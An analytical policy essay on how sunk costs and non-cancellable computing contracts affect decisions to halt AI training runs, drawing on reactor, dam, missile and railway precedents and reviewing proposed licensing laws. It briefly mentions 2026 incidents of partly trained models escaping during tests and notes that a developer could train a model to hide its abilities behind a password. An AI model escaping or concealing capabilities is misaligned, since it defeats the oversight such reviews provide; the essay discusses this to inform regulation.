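Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the funding between lenders can make a threat to refuse more money believable. If the second payment comes from a different lender, the first lender must share the proceeds and so has less reason to supervise the project well. The finished model might then be worth only $190 million, so it no longer makes sense to pay $200 million to finish it. The project stops, and teams with poor plans know in advance that it will. The same arrangement can also stop slow projects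 that deserve the extra money.

### What the evidence from AI companies supports

The best-documented pressure to continue in AI is the fear of losing to rivals, which doesn't depend on past spending. In a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi reports that the company's core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so the wording may exaggerate how much this fear drives particular decisions. But the fear is consistent with Anthropic's safety policy, which makes its firm commitments to delay depend on what competitors do.

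Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that the convincing cases of sunk-cost behaviour mostly involve organisations, and that causes such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does. This seems plausible for AI companies, and if it is true, teaching boards about the fallacy would change little.

Non-cancellable contracts are also well documented, and they give a company a sound reason to continue a run when the freed chips would be worth little. A shortage of money is a much weaker reason for the largest developers. According to thezvi, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could abandon a run costing several hundred million dollars and still afford another. This wealth probably softens its budget constraint, because its executives could always pay for a second stage. That is an inference from the accounts,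 and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's researchers propose poor runs because they expect executives to rescue them with more money.

Some conditions for escalation are present. According to thezvi, a single special share gives Anthropic's founders, voting together, 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. So the people responsible for the company's big commitments will often judge them later, like the students in Staw's experiment who had chosen the failing product line. Whether they escalate is unknown. Some of the research computing that Denain and Wu counted went to models that companies never released, which suggests that developers do abandon some work.

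The public halts of 2026 are weak evidence of whether companies can overcome the error. Anthropic postponed pretraining before the run had started, and OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold when it could easily have used the chips for something else. (Anthropic's delay does count against thezvi's reading of the prospectus, that the company wouldn't slow down on its own.) A better test would be a company dropping a nearly finished model when its chips would then sit idle and no outside incident explained the decision.

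There is no public evidence that an AI company has signed contracts early to influence a review. Developers have ordinary reasons to sign a year or more ahead, since long contracts are cheaper and capacity is scarce. A company trying to limit a regulator's options would also prefer contracts it couldn't leave, but Anthropic obtained the right to leave its SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice. And there is hardly anyone to influence at present, because no American or European authority can make a developer wait for permission to train.

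A law requiring permission for large training runs would give developers a motive to commit money before it took effect. If legislators passed the law a year ahead, developers could use that year to sign contracts for their next clusters.

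## Reactors, a dam, a missile and a railway reviewed after spending began

Since the 1950s, governments have had to decide whether to finish half-built reactors, dams, weapons and railways, and they have counted the money already spent in quite different ways. No government has yet had to make this decision about a half-finished training run.

| Project and decision date | Spent by then | Cost of stopping | Rule | Decision | Outcome |
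|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 reactor, 1961 | Millions of dollars | Not counted | Builder bears the risk until a final safety finding | Continue | Some fuel melted in 1966; closed in 1972 |
| Shoreham reactor, 1989 | About $5.5bn | About $186m to dismantle | Negotiated settlement | Close | Never sold power commercially |
| Tellico Dam, January 1979 | More than $103m | $5m to remove the earth dam, with about $40m of land to sell | Benefits must clearly outweigh the alternatives | Refuse | Congress ordered completion that September |
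| Sentinel missile, July 2024 | Not in the published findings | Not in the published findings | Termination unless an official makes five findings | Continue, restructured | No new cost figure by September 2026 |
| High Speed 2, February 2020 | £8bn to £9bn | About £3bn | Cost-benefit review | Continue | Government later dropped most northern sections |
| High Speed 2, first phase, 2023 | Over £20bn | About £11bn | Remaining benefits against remaining costs | Continue | Still being built |

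### Permission to build and permission to operate

American law originally required a company to obtain a permit to build a nuclear plant and then, once the plant was built, to apply for a separate licence to operate it. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, gave the Power Reactor Development Company a permit to build an experimental reactor, later called Fermi 1, on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Two months earlier, the Commission's safety advisers had said they lacked the information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

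The Commission found reasonable assurance that a plant "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk, and postponed a definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. Three labour unions objected. *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review, recounts that the Commission confirmed the permit in 1959 and that an appeals court then set it aside.

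In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit. The Court held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, and it refused to assume that the Commission would fail to protect the public at the second step. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, added that the company had known it was building at its own risk and could lose everything.

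Justice Douglas argued in his dissent that the Commission had to make a safety finding before anyone built anything, because the law treats a construction permit as a kind of licence and requires a safety finding for licences. He added that, in practice, once a company has invested millions, momentum favours the company over the public, and no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive, useless project.

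Under the break-even formula, past spending makes even an unbiased reviewer more willing to continue, which partly supports Douglas. But the law required adequate protection of the public for an operating licence, and a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the regulator may not consider cost when deciding what is adequate. That standard stays the same however much the builder has spent. Investment can still affect the reviewers' judgement of whether a plant meets it, and Douglas was probably right to worry about that.

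Fermi 1 began operating in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, though the accident injured nobody. One accident can't show whether the investment had swayed the reviewers, but refusals at the second step were rare. No licensing board refused an operating licence until January 1984, when one rejected the Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the construction. After more inspections and hearings, the same board approved the plant that October.

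### Shoreham and the combined licence

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, passed both federal steps but never sold power commercially. The Long Island Lighting Company received the plant's construction permit in 1973. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, began requiring plans to evacuate the area within about ten miles of a plant. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to help plan one, and New York's governor backed the county.

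The company had first expected the plant to cost less than $100 million but spent about $5.5 billion on it. In February 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1, in return for years of higher electricity rates. The federal regulator still issued a full-power licence that April.

The county and state stopped Shoreham by withholding cooperation the plant needed, not by comparing its remaining costs and benefits. They had no authority over reactor safety. Customers paid for much of the loss through their bills, and shareholders paid for some because state regulators had already barred the company from charging customers for about $1.4 billion of wasteful spending.

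Testing the reactor made it much more expensive to dismantle. The company had run it at up to 5 percent of full power, which made parts of it radioactive, and dismantling it cost about $186 million.

The federal regulator introduced a combined licence in 1989, and Congress confirmed it in 1992. A company now gets permission to build and operate a plant in one decision, before major construction. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The regulator checks the results before the company loads fuel, and opponents can get a hearing at that stage mainly on whether the plant meets those criteria. Most of the argument now happens while little money is at stake, as Douglas wanted, and a late surprise like Shoreham's is less likely. The company also needs a nearly complete design at the start.

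The combined licence did not remove the commercial risk. Two pairs of reactors of the same design received such licences in early 2012, one in Georgia and one in South Carolina. The main contractor for both projects went bankrupt in 2017, and the owners in South Carolina abandoned their reactors after spending about $9 billion. Georgia's regulators let construction continue, and both reactors there now produce power, but they cost more than twice the original estimate.

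### The dam that was 95 percent complete

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that builds dams and generates power, began work on the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, and opponents of the dam sued under the Endangered Species Act in 1976.

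By the trial in April 1976, TVA had spent about $78 million. The judge found that abandoning the dam would waste $53 million of that, and he let the work continue. An appeals court reversed him in January 1977, when the project was about 90 percent complete and TVA had spent roughly another $25 million. Open Casebook notes that Congress approved money for the dam every year, and that committees in both houses backed the full amount even after the court order.

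In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the halt. It read the Act as giving endangered species priority over an agency's other goals "whatever the cost", so neither the money spent nor the value of the dam could change the result. The court order still let TVA finish roads and bridges that would be useful even without a reservoir.

Congress then created a committee, made up mostly of cabinet members and other senior officials, that could exempt projects from the Act. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the committee had to find that there was no reasonable and prudent alternative, that the project's benefits "clearly outweigh" those of the alternatives, and that the project served the public interest. At least five of the seven members had to agree.

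The committee's staff compared finishing the dam with partly removing it and developing the valley around a free-flowing river. Their report, published with the meeting's transcript by the Department of the Interior (1979), converts all the figures to yearly amounts:

| Yearly value ($m) | Finish the dam | Develop the river |
|---|---|---|
| Measured benefits | 6.50 | 5.10 |
| Remaining building costs, plus running costs | 3.19 | 2.26 |
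| Value of the land if sold | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Net | −0.72 | −1.19 |

Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economic adviser, told the committee on 23 January 1979 that the project was 95 percent complete and that, even counting only the cost of finishing it, "it doesn't pay". All seven members voted to refuse the exemption.

As people often point out, the nearly finished dam failed its review even with sunk costs left out. The table shows that this result depends on the land. The dam's benefits were about twice the remaining spending, but it failed because TVA owned 38,000 acres that it could sell instead of flooding. TVA counted the land as free because it had already paid for it. That payment was a sunk cost, but the land still had a reuse value *R*, which the staff were right to include.

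The staff may have set *R* too high, though. They valued the land at $40 million and converted that to a yearly amount using private investors' discount rate of 10 percent, but used the government's rate of 6.625 percent for the dam. They chose the higher rate for the land because private owners would have used it. At the lower rate, the land is worth only $2.76 million a year, and the dam comes out $0.55 million ahead. The result is too close for the review to be remembered as showing that the dam was plainly a waste of money.

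The staff also warned that the measured figures were incomplete. The figures included no monetary value for the fish, and the dam would flood most of the valley's 280 archaeological sites. Finishing the dam was worth $0.47 million a year more than the river plan, but with so many of the dam's losses unmeasured, the committee could easily conclude that its benefits did not clearly outweigh those of the alternative. The test placed the burden of proof on the project, so a close result meant refusal.

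The description "95 percent complete" was misleading too. *The Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam Project* (1977), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, put TVA's estimate of the cost to finish at $13 million to $19 million. By the time the committee met, the estimate had risen to about $35 million, partly because the dam needed a larger spillway to handle extreme floods. That brought the estimated total to $144.8 million, of which TVA had spent only about 76 percent. Of the $103.2 million spent by February 1977, only $22.5 million was for dams. Roads, bridges and utilities had cost more, and some of those would be useful whether or not the project was finished.

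A survey mailed to 190,000 local households mentioned the 95 percent figure before asking whether the government should finish the dam, and 82 percent of the 13,046 people who replied said yes. The wording resembles Arkes and Blumer's experiment with the nearly finished plane, and few households replied, so the survey is poor evidence of what people would have thought without seeing the figure.

Congress overruled the committee within the year. Supporters attached an exemption to a spending bill, Carter signed the bill in September 1979, and TVA filled the reservoir that November. EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* credits Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers with the exemption.

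The fish survived, because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more populations elsewhere. The government downgraded it to threatened in 1984 and removed it from the list in 2022. In 1979 the staff had noted that some fish experts expected a proper search to find other populations, although TVA's extensive search had found none. The estimate of harm was much too high, and a better search might have shown this for far less than the cost of a three-year legal fight.

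### Sentinel and the presumption of termination

The Nunn-McCurdy Act, first passed in 1982, requires the United States to review weapons programmes whose costs rise too far. A programme has a "critical" breach when its cost per unit rises 25 percent above the current baseline or 50 percent above the original one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that Congress added the original baseline because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by adopting a new forecast as the baseline.

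Since 2009 the law has presumed that a programme with a critical breach will end. According to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must terminate it unless he or she certifies that:

- it is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement;
- the new cost estimates are reasonable;
- it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it;
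- its managers can control further costs.

The review must estimate the cost of completing the programme, with and without changes to the requirements, and the rough cost of alternatives. The law doesn't require the review to consider what the government has already spent, in line with the usual advice to ignore sunk costs. It doesn't explicitly require an estimate of the cost of cancelling either, although decision-makers should consider that.

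Sentinel is a land-based nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III missiles that the Air Force has kept on alert since 1970. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical cost breach, an increase of at least 37 percent according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). On 8 July the Department of Defense certified the programme to continue. It announced a new total of $140.9 billion for a modified, cheaper version, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate.

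The money already spent probably had little to do with the Sentinel decision. The Department of Defense's *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision* quotes the Air Force's acquisition chief, Andrew Hunter, as saying that all of the cost growth had "not yet occurred". The main development contract, signed in 2020, was worth $13.3 billion, less than a tenth of the new estimate. Nearly all of the cost could therefore still be avoided, at least in principle, and the decision depended on whether anything else could do the job.

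Officials compared Sentinel with four or five alternatives, including keeping Minuteman III until about 2070 and basing missiles on mobile launchers. They said each was too expensive, failed to meet the military's requirements, or both. They did not give the figures at the briefing, so outsiders couldn't check the comparison. The result of such a comparison also depends on how closely the requirements describe the chosen system, since a close enough description rules out every alternative.

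The review did improve the programme in one respect. It found that when the Pentagon approved full development in September 2020, the design of the silos and launch centres was not far enough along for a good cost estimate. William LaPlante, the official in charge, withdrew that approval, called Milestone B. The law then bars most new contracts until the programme regains approval, which limits further commitments without stopping all the work.

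The new approval has taken longer than planned. Hunter expected the restructuring to take 18 to 24 months, and so to end by July 2026. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026) reports that the Air Force still hoped for approval by the end of the year, but the general in charge said in September that he was not "anywhere near a number" for the cost. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reports that he thought the Air Force had settled most of the launch-centre design by then.

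The Air Force has also changed the plan again. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* quotes an official notice of 9 October 2026 that reusing the old launch sites "could not be carried forward". The 2024 estimate appears to have assumed a good deal of reuse, so the figure that officials certified as reasonable may be for a system that won't be built. A new environmental review won't finish until spring 2028, more than a year after the expected approval.

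GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) warns that delays may keep Minuteman III in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned, so the Air Force may have to use part of the option it rejected.

Termination is rare, even with the presumption in its favour. The Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, and the campaign group POGO reports in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* that only four of those programmes ended through the Act. Thirteen of the breaches were of the less serious kind, which doesn't trigger the presumption, so four out of 24 is a fairer figure. Breaches have since become less common, with 12 critical ones in the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

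A low termination rate suggests that a presumption of termination has limited force when the officials who can override it belong to the department that wants the weapon. It doesn't prove that reviewers are too lenient, because finishing may often be the better choice by the time a breach appears.

### High Speed 2

The British government planned High Speed 2 as a railway from London to Birmingham, with branches to Manchester and Leeds. In August 2019, with costs far above the budget, ministers asked Douglas Oakervee, a former chairman of the company building it, to review whether the project should continue.

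The government had already spent £8 billion to £9 billion on HS2 when the Oakervee Review appeared in February 2020. The review put the further cost of cancelling the railway at about £3 billion. Of these sums, only the £3 billion still depended on whether the government cancelled, and some of it would probably have been a transfer to British contractors.

Oakervee found that the whole network would produce benefits worth about 1.3 to 1.5 times its cost, and that no alternative railway scheme was ready to build. He recommended going ahead, with reservations. His deputy, Lord Berkeley, disagreed and published a separate report that put the cost above £100 billion. The government approved the railway the day the review came out.

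The British government later cut the parts of HS2 on which it had spent least. In 2021 it dropped most of the branch to Leeds, and in October 2023 it cancelled the rest of the line north of Birmingham, which it said would free £36 billion. Most of that spending could still be avoided, so the northern sections would also be the easiest to stop under the break-even formula.

The cuts then weakened the case for the London to Birmingham section, which was already being built, because much of its benefit depended on trains continuing north. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2024 that the total cost of the shortened line would be well above its benefits. The transport department still judged it worth finishing, because it excluded the money already spent and took into account the roughly £11 billion needed to make the construction sites safe and restore them if work stopped. On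 that basis, the benefits were 1.1 to 1.8 times the costs.

Here a real project failed a review of its whole cost but passed a review of the remaining cost. In the earlier notation, *R* was about minus £11 billion. Stopping would have freed very little and left a large bill, so the line could have passed even if its benefits had been several billion pounds less than the remaining cost. Ministers approved the line in 2020 for the sake of a network they later chose not to build. Reviewers of one stage should therefore check how much of its benefit depends on later approvals, just as the value of a training run depends on permission to release the model.

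### What carries over to training runs

In one respect, a training run should be easier to stop than any of these projects. A tunnel under the English countryside has no other use and a tested reactor has to be dismantled, but a computing cluster can start another job within days. So while chips are scarce, the money already committed is a poor reason to continue. If there is a glut, the situation is closer to the railway's, though the developer would have no land to restore.

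The Sentinel review took 172 days from the Air Force's notice to the decision, which is longer than the 122 days of pretraining in the $810 million example. If the developer had to pause on 1 April 2028 for a review of that length, its six-month reservation would be almost over by the time the review ended. Slow procedures can work for a training run only if they take place before the developer books the cluster. Any review during the run would need tests, evidence and decision-makers ready in advance.

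The combined licence is a partial answer because it settles the acceptance tests before construction. A developer and a reviewer could likewise agree before pretraining which results would stop the run. But engineers can specify in detail what a finished reactor should do, while scaling laws can't yet be used to predict a model's particular abilities in such detail. Sentinel shows the risk of approving a project before its design is mature enough to forecast.

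Some of the older rules would also be useful with little change. Nunn-McCurdy measures cost growth against the original forecast. A developer could likewise compare a model's abilities and risks with the original predictions, so that nobody could hide a surprise by revising them. The court order at Tellico let TVA build roads that would be useful even without the dam. A regulator could similarly let a developer contract for general-purpose computing that it could resell, while barring contracts and spending that only make sense if a particular run goes ahead.

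Refusing permission once the work is finished protects the public less when the product is a model, because a thief could copy the model and run it in another country, which nobody could do with the Shoreham reactor. But developers can pause a training run for a long time at less cost, because they can store a checkpoint. A dam's concrete and machinery deteriorate if work stops for five years, while a stored checkpoint loses value mainly because rivals move ahead.

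AI training differs most from these older projects in when it can cause harm. A reactor exposes nobody to radiation until someone loads the fuel and starts it, so two-step licensing could safely leave the definitive finding until late. A partly trained model can already act during tests, as the OpenAI and Anthropic escapes of 2026 showed, and staff may use a finished one for weeks before release. Tellico is the closest older case, because its unfinished earth dam kept young snail darters from swimming back upstream to spawn, years before TVA filled the reservoir.

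## Proposals for government permission before training

The most detailed plan for licensing training runs is Salvador's *Certified Safe*, which adapts the procedures that American regulators use for aircraft and drugs. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy. A developer would need its permission to train a model and again to release it.

### How the two permissions would work

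While still planning a run, the developer tells the agency how much compute it intends to use, including all training after pretraining. Any model above 10^26 FLOP needs permission, and the agency could also require it for a model slightly below that threshold with an unusual design. The $810 million example run would need permission, since its pretraining alone takes about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developer then applies to train. The application has five parts:

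- the model's design, its training data and the kind of release the developer plans;
- a timetable showing how much compute each stage of training will use;
- forecasts of the model's test scores at several checkpoints, each with a margin of error;
- safety measures for the training period, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
- evidence that the data centers can protect a model worth stealing.

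A board of officials and independent experts reviews the application, especially the forecasts and the security. If the board is satisfied, the agency issues a Training Authorization, which lists the approved data centers and the amount of compute the run will use.

During training, inspectors check that the developer is keeping to its plan, and the developer tests the model at each checkpoint. If a score falls outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts. Scores much better than expected can lead to stricter security, and in extreme cases the board can pause the run. Salvador's example is a model that matches the best existing models a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly.

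The board can also pause a run if the revised forecasts would probably not have won permission originally. That holds the run to its original break-even probability. In the earlier $5 billion example, the board would stop the run at any risk above 0.4 percent, although finishing it would be better for society at risks up to 0.8 percent. The rule gives developers a good reason to forecast honestly, but a board that enforced it when the risk was between those two figures would be accepting a loss to society to deter others.

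While training continues, the agency lists the requirements for release (the "certification basis") and the developer plans tests for each one. The developer runs the tests once the model is finished. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, which it should choose in secret. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can alter the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release that the requirement doesn't cover. The agency can suspend or revoke its approval later if inspections go badly.

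### What the plan borrows

The certification basis comes from aviation, where the requirements are extremely specific. One rule requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from a height of 400 feet after take-off. Regulators add special conditions for new features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 such conditions. Salvador wants requirements for AI to be as concrete as possible, but accepts that early ones may have to be broad principles.

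Drug regulation is a better precedent than aircraft regulation for requiring permission to train. An aircraft maker can build a prototype without endangering the public, because the danger starts when it flies. A drug company can't give a new compound to people until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had up to 30 days to review the planned trial. Training an AI model that could escape or be stolen is more like running the trial than building the prototype.

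### Five problems that Salvador leaves open

The ban on unapproved use inside the company may be the hardest rule to enforce. After a supervised run, a developer could secretly copy the model and let its own engineers use it. It could also win approval for one model and release another, or train a model to hide its abilities from anyone who lacks a password. Salvador suggests protecting whistleblowers, since it was a Volkswagen employee who told regulators in 2015 that the company's cars were cheating on emissions tests.

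Regulators would also have difficulty writing the requirements, because they have to list every condition that would make a model safe to release and then find a reliable test for each. Without the decades of accidents that aviation regulators have to learn from, a list for AI will probably omit some dangers, and several faults that look harmless may combine into a serious one.

The fourth is the compute threshold. Salvador cites a forecast that matching the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, at a cost of over $150 million, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The agency would then need to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, but also raise it to keep its workload manageable. Magic's efficient pretraining run cost around $0.5 million, which suggests the forecast was reasonable. Salvador also expected only a few applications a year,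 whereas Epoch AI now projects more than 200 models above the threshold by the start of 2030.

The last is the time and money American developers would have to spend on licensing. Salvador thinks all five need substantial further work before a licensing system could succeed, so the plan describes what an agency would have to build but is not a bill ready for a vote.

The developer needs permission before pretraining, but it can sign for a cluster before getting that permission. The application may even encourage signing early, because the developer has to show which data centers it will use. If the example developer signed in March 2027 and the agency refused permission in March 2028, the refusal would save only about $150 million of the $810 million.

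### Duties and emergency powers in American bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely, but not anyone's permission. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

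Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

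The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Fines could reach $10 million a day for each violation, about three times the daily cost of the example cluster.

If the Secretary stopped the example run on 1 June 2028, halfway through pretraining, the provisional order alone could idle $135 million of reserved computing unless the developer found other work for the chips. If a final order followed on the 45th day, it would last until mid-October, two weeks after the reservation ended, so an order meant to be temporary could end the run.

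The Secretary may not have the authority to act that early. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the example run doesn't reach that total until about a week into June. But a court might accept an earlier order, because the bill also counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training such a model.

Private verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would carry out routine oversight. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. It would judge whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

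In the earlier notation, that standard is *B* > *pH*, which leaves out training costs. For the $5 billion run it gives a limit of 0.9 percent both before and after the money is spent, so a developer couldn't loosen the limit by spending early. But 0.9 percent is more than twice the 0.4 percent at which a reviewer counting all the costs would refuse to let the run start.

Under HB9925, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That would probably rule out another improvised export-control letter like the one about Fable 5, at least when officials gave that reason. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on several of the same subjects, including those in SB 53. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending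 in committee.

Representative Ted Lieu proposed another emergency power in July. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that companies would have to tell the government about incidents and prepare responses ranging from slowing a model down to shutting it off. Lieu argued that officials had been forced to use an export law against Anthropic's models because they had no better option.

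### Anthropic's proposals

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei outlined legislation that Anthropic was proposing. Outside testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. He compared this to aviation safety and warned that AI might soon need tougher rules if it became more like nuclear material that could be made into weapons.

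His November essay extended the idea to training. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reports that the proposal would let the government block training or deployment if a model's abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Companies would also have to assess the risks of training and using models internally. Published accounts of the essay don't give the limits, so it is hard to tell whether officials would act before pretraining or only after testing a checkpoint.

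Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. At Anthropic's recent pace, with three unreleased models finishing training between July and October, the next model would often be ready before the wait for the previous one was over. Researchers would always work with a model at least two or three months old. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI considers the waits too short, and told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

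Others doubt that Anthropic will support such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who agrees with much of the essay. He points out that the company's lobbyists had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic danger. A bill that follows the essay closely would best test Bullock's criticism, because Anthropic would then have to support or oppose it in public.

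### A ban and a pause

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

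The sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A court might well decide that existing models qualify. The bill's summary does not define "advanced AI development", so a developer couldn't tell from it whether signing a computing contract would count. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

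Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. The bill would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. That could prevent a developer from committing money to an unbuilt cluster, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model in an existing data center. It would also block data centers meant for ordinary computing.

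### Limits on capability, measured by perplexity

A law like the one in Amodei's November outline would need a way to tell when a model had passed a limit. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If a passage has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*th one a probability of *p*ᵢ, its perplexity is

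$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely choices. Better models have lower perplexity.

A perplexity limit would help with early decisions because scaling laws predict average error fairly well. A developer could estimate, before signing a contract for a cluster, whether a run would cross the next limit, and a reviewer could then check the actual perplexity at every checkpoint. The limit would also catch an efficient run like Magic's, which could stay far below a compute threshold.

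But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at its perplexity limit could therefore put its compute into reinforcement learning and make the model more capable without changing its score.

A developer could also get around the limit by changing how its model divides up text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one reads it as four tokens and the other as three. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 16. A regulator could fix this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token. It would be harder to stop a developer from leaving out training data that resembles the test passages. Perplexity might therefore work as an early warning alongside tests of particular abilities, but it would be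 a poor limit on its own.

### Which proposals come early enough

The table applies each proposal to the $810 million run. SB 1047 appears because it is the nearest American precedent.

| Proposal | What it could block | Earliest point in the example | Avoidable then ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium | New buildings | Before the contract, if the data center doesn't exist yet | 800 |
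| Superintelligence ban | All advanced development during the pause | Possibly before the contract | Up to 800 |
| *Certified Safe* | Training, then release | Before pretraining | 150 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training without the required precautions | Before pretraining | 150 |
| Amodei's November outline | Training or release past a capability limit | Before pretraining at best | 150 or less |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, use or release in an emergency | During pretraining | 150 or less |
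| Anthropic's June proposal | Release | After testing | 20 |

Only the two proposals from Sanders could stop the example developer before it commits $600 million, and neither involves judging the particular run. Every proposal under which someone would examine the run allows the developer to commit the money first.

### Keeping a refusal affordable

A government could require developers to get permission before they sign a computing contract, or it could make the contract cheaper to get out of. The published outlines of these proposals don't cover computing contracts, so most of the remedies below come from other fields.

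**Early provisional permission.** American nuclear regulators can issue an early site permit, which settles whether a site is suitable before a company decides to build there. Before a developer signs the contract, an AI regulator could decide on matters it can already judge, such as the planned compute, the security of the data center and the developer's record. It would also specify which checkpoint results would later stop the run. The closest AI proposal is Salvador's planning talks between developer and agency, but these are informal and don't give the developer a decision.

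The regulator would have to word such a permission carefully. Germany's experience with its nuclear plants suggests that a state may owe compensation if it encourages an investment and then reverses its policy. A developer that had accepted the stopping conditions in writing before committing the money would have a much weaker claim to compensation.

**Staged contracts.** Companies already buy some computing on terms they can leave, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, but not in order to make safety reviews easier. Suppose the example developer could cancel its last four months of computing on 1 June 2028 for a fee of $90 million, instead of owing $360 million. What that right is worth depends on the market:

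| Value of the freed cluster | Loss without the right to cancel ($m) | Loss with it ($m) | Value of the right if a halt has a 20% chance ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the rent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the rent | 180 | 90 | 18 |
| A tenth of the rent | 324 | 90 | 47 |

In the worst market, the developer should be willing to pay up to about 8 percent more for the $600 million contract to obtain this right. A supplier that expects a glut will also charge more for it. The fee only transfers money from the developer to the supplier, but a lower fee makes the developer less likely to finish a bad run just to avoid paying it.

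A developer's contract could include a release clause that lets it leave for a set fee if the government refuses permission. Companies that agree to merge often set a similar fee in case competition authorities don't approve the deal. Adobe agreed in 2022 to buy the design company Figma for $20 billion, but gave up the following year after European and British regulators objected, and paid Figma $1 billion, or 5 percent of the price. At the same rate, the example developer could leave its $600 million contract for $30 million.

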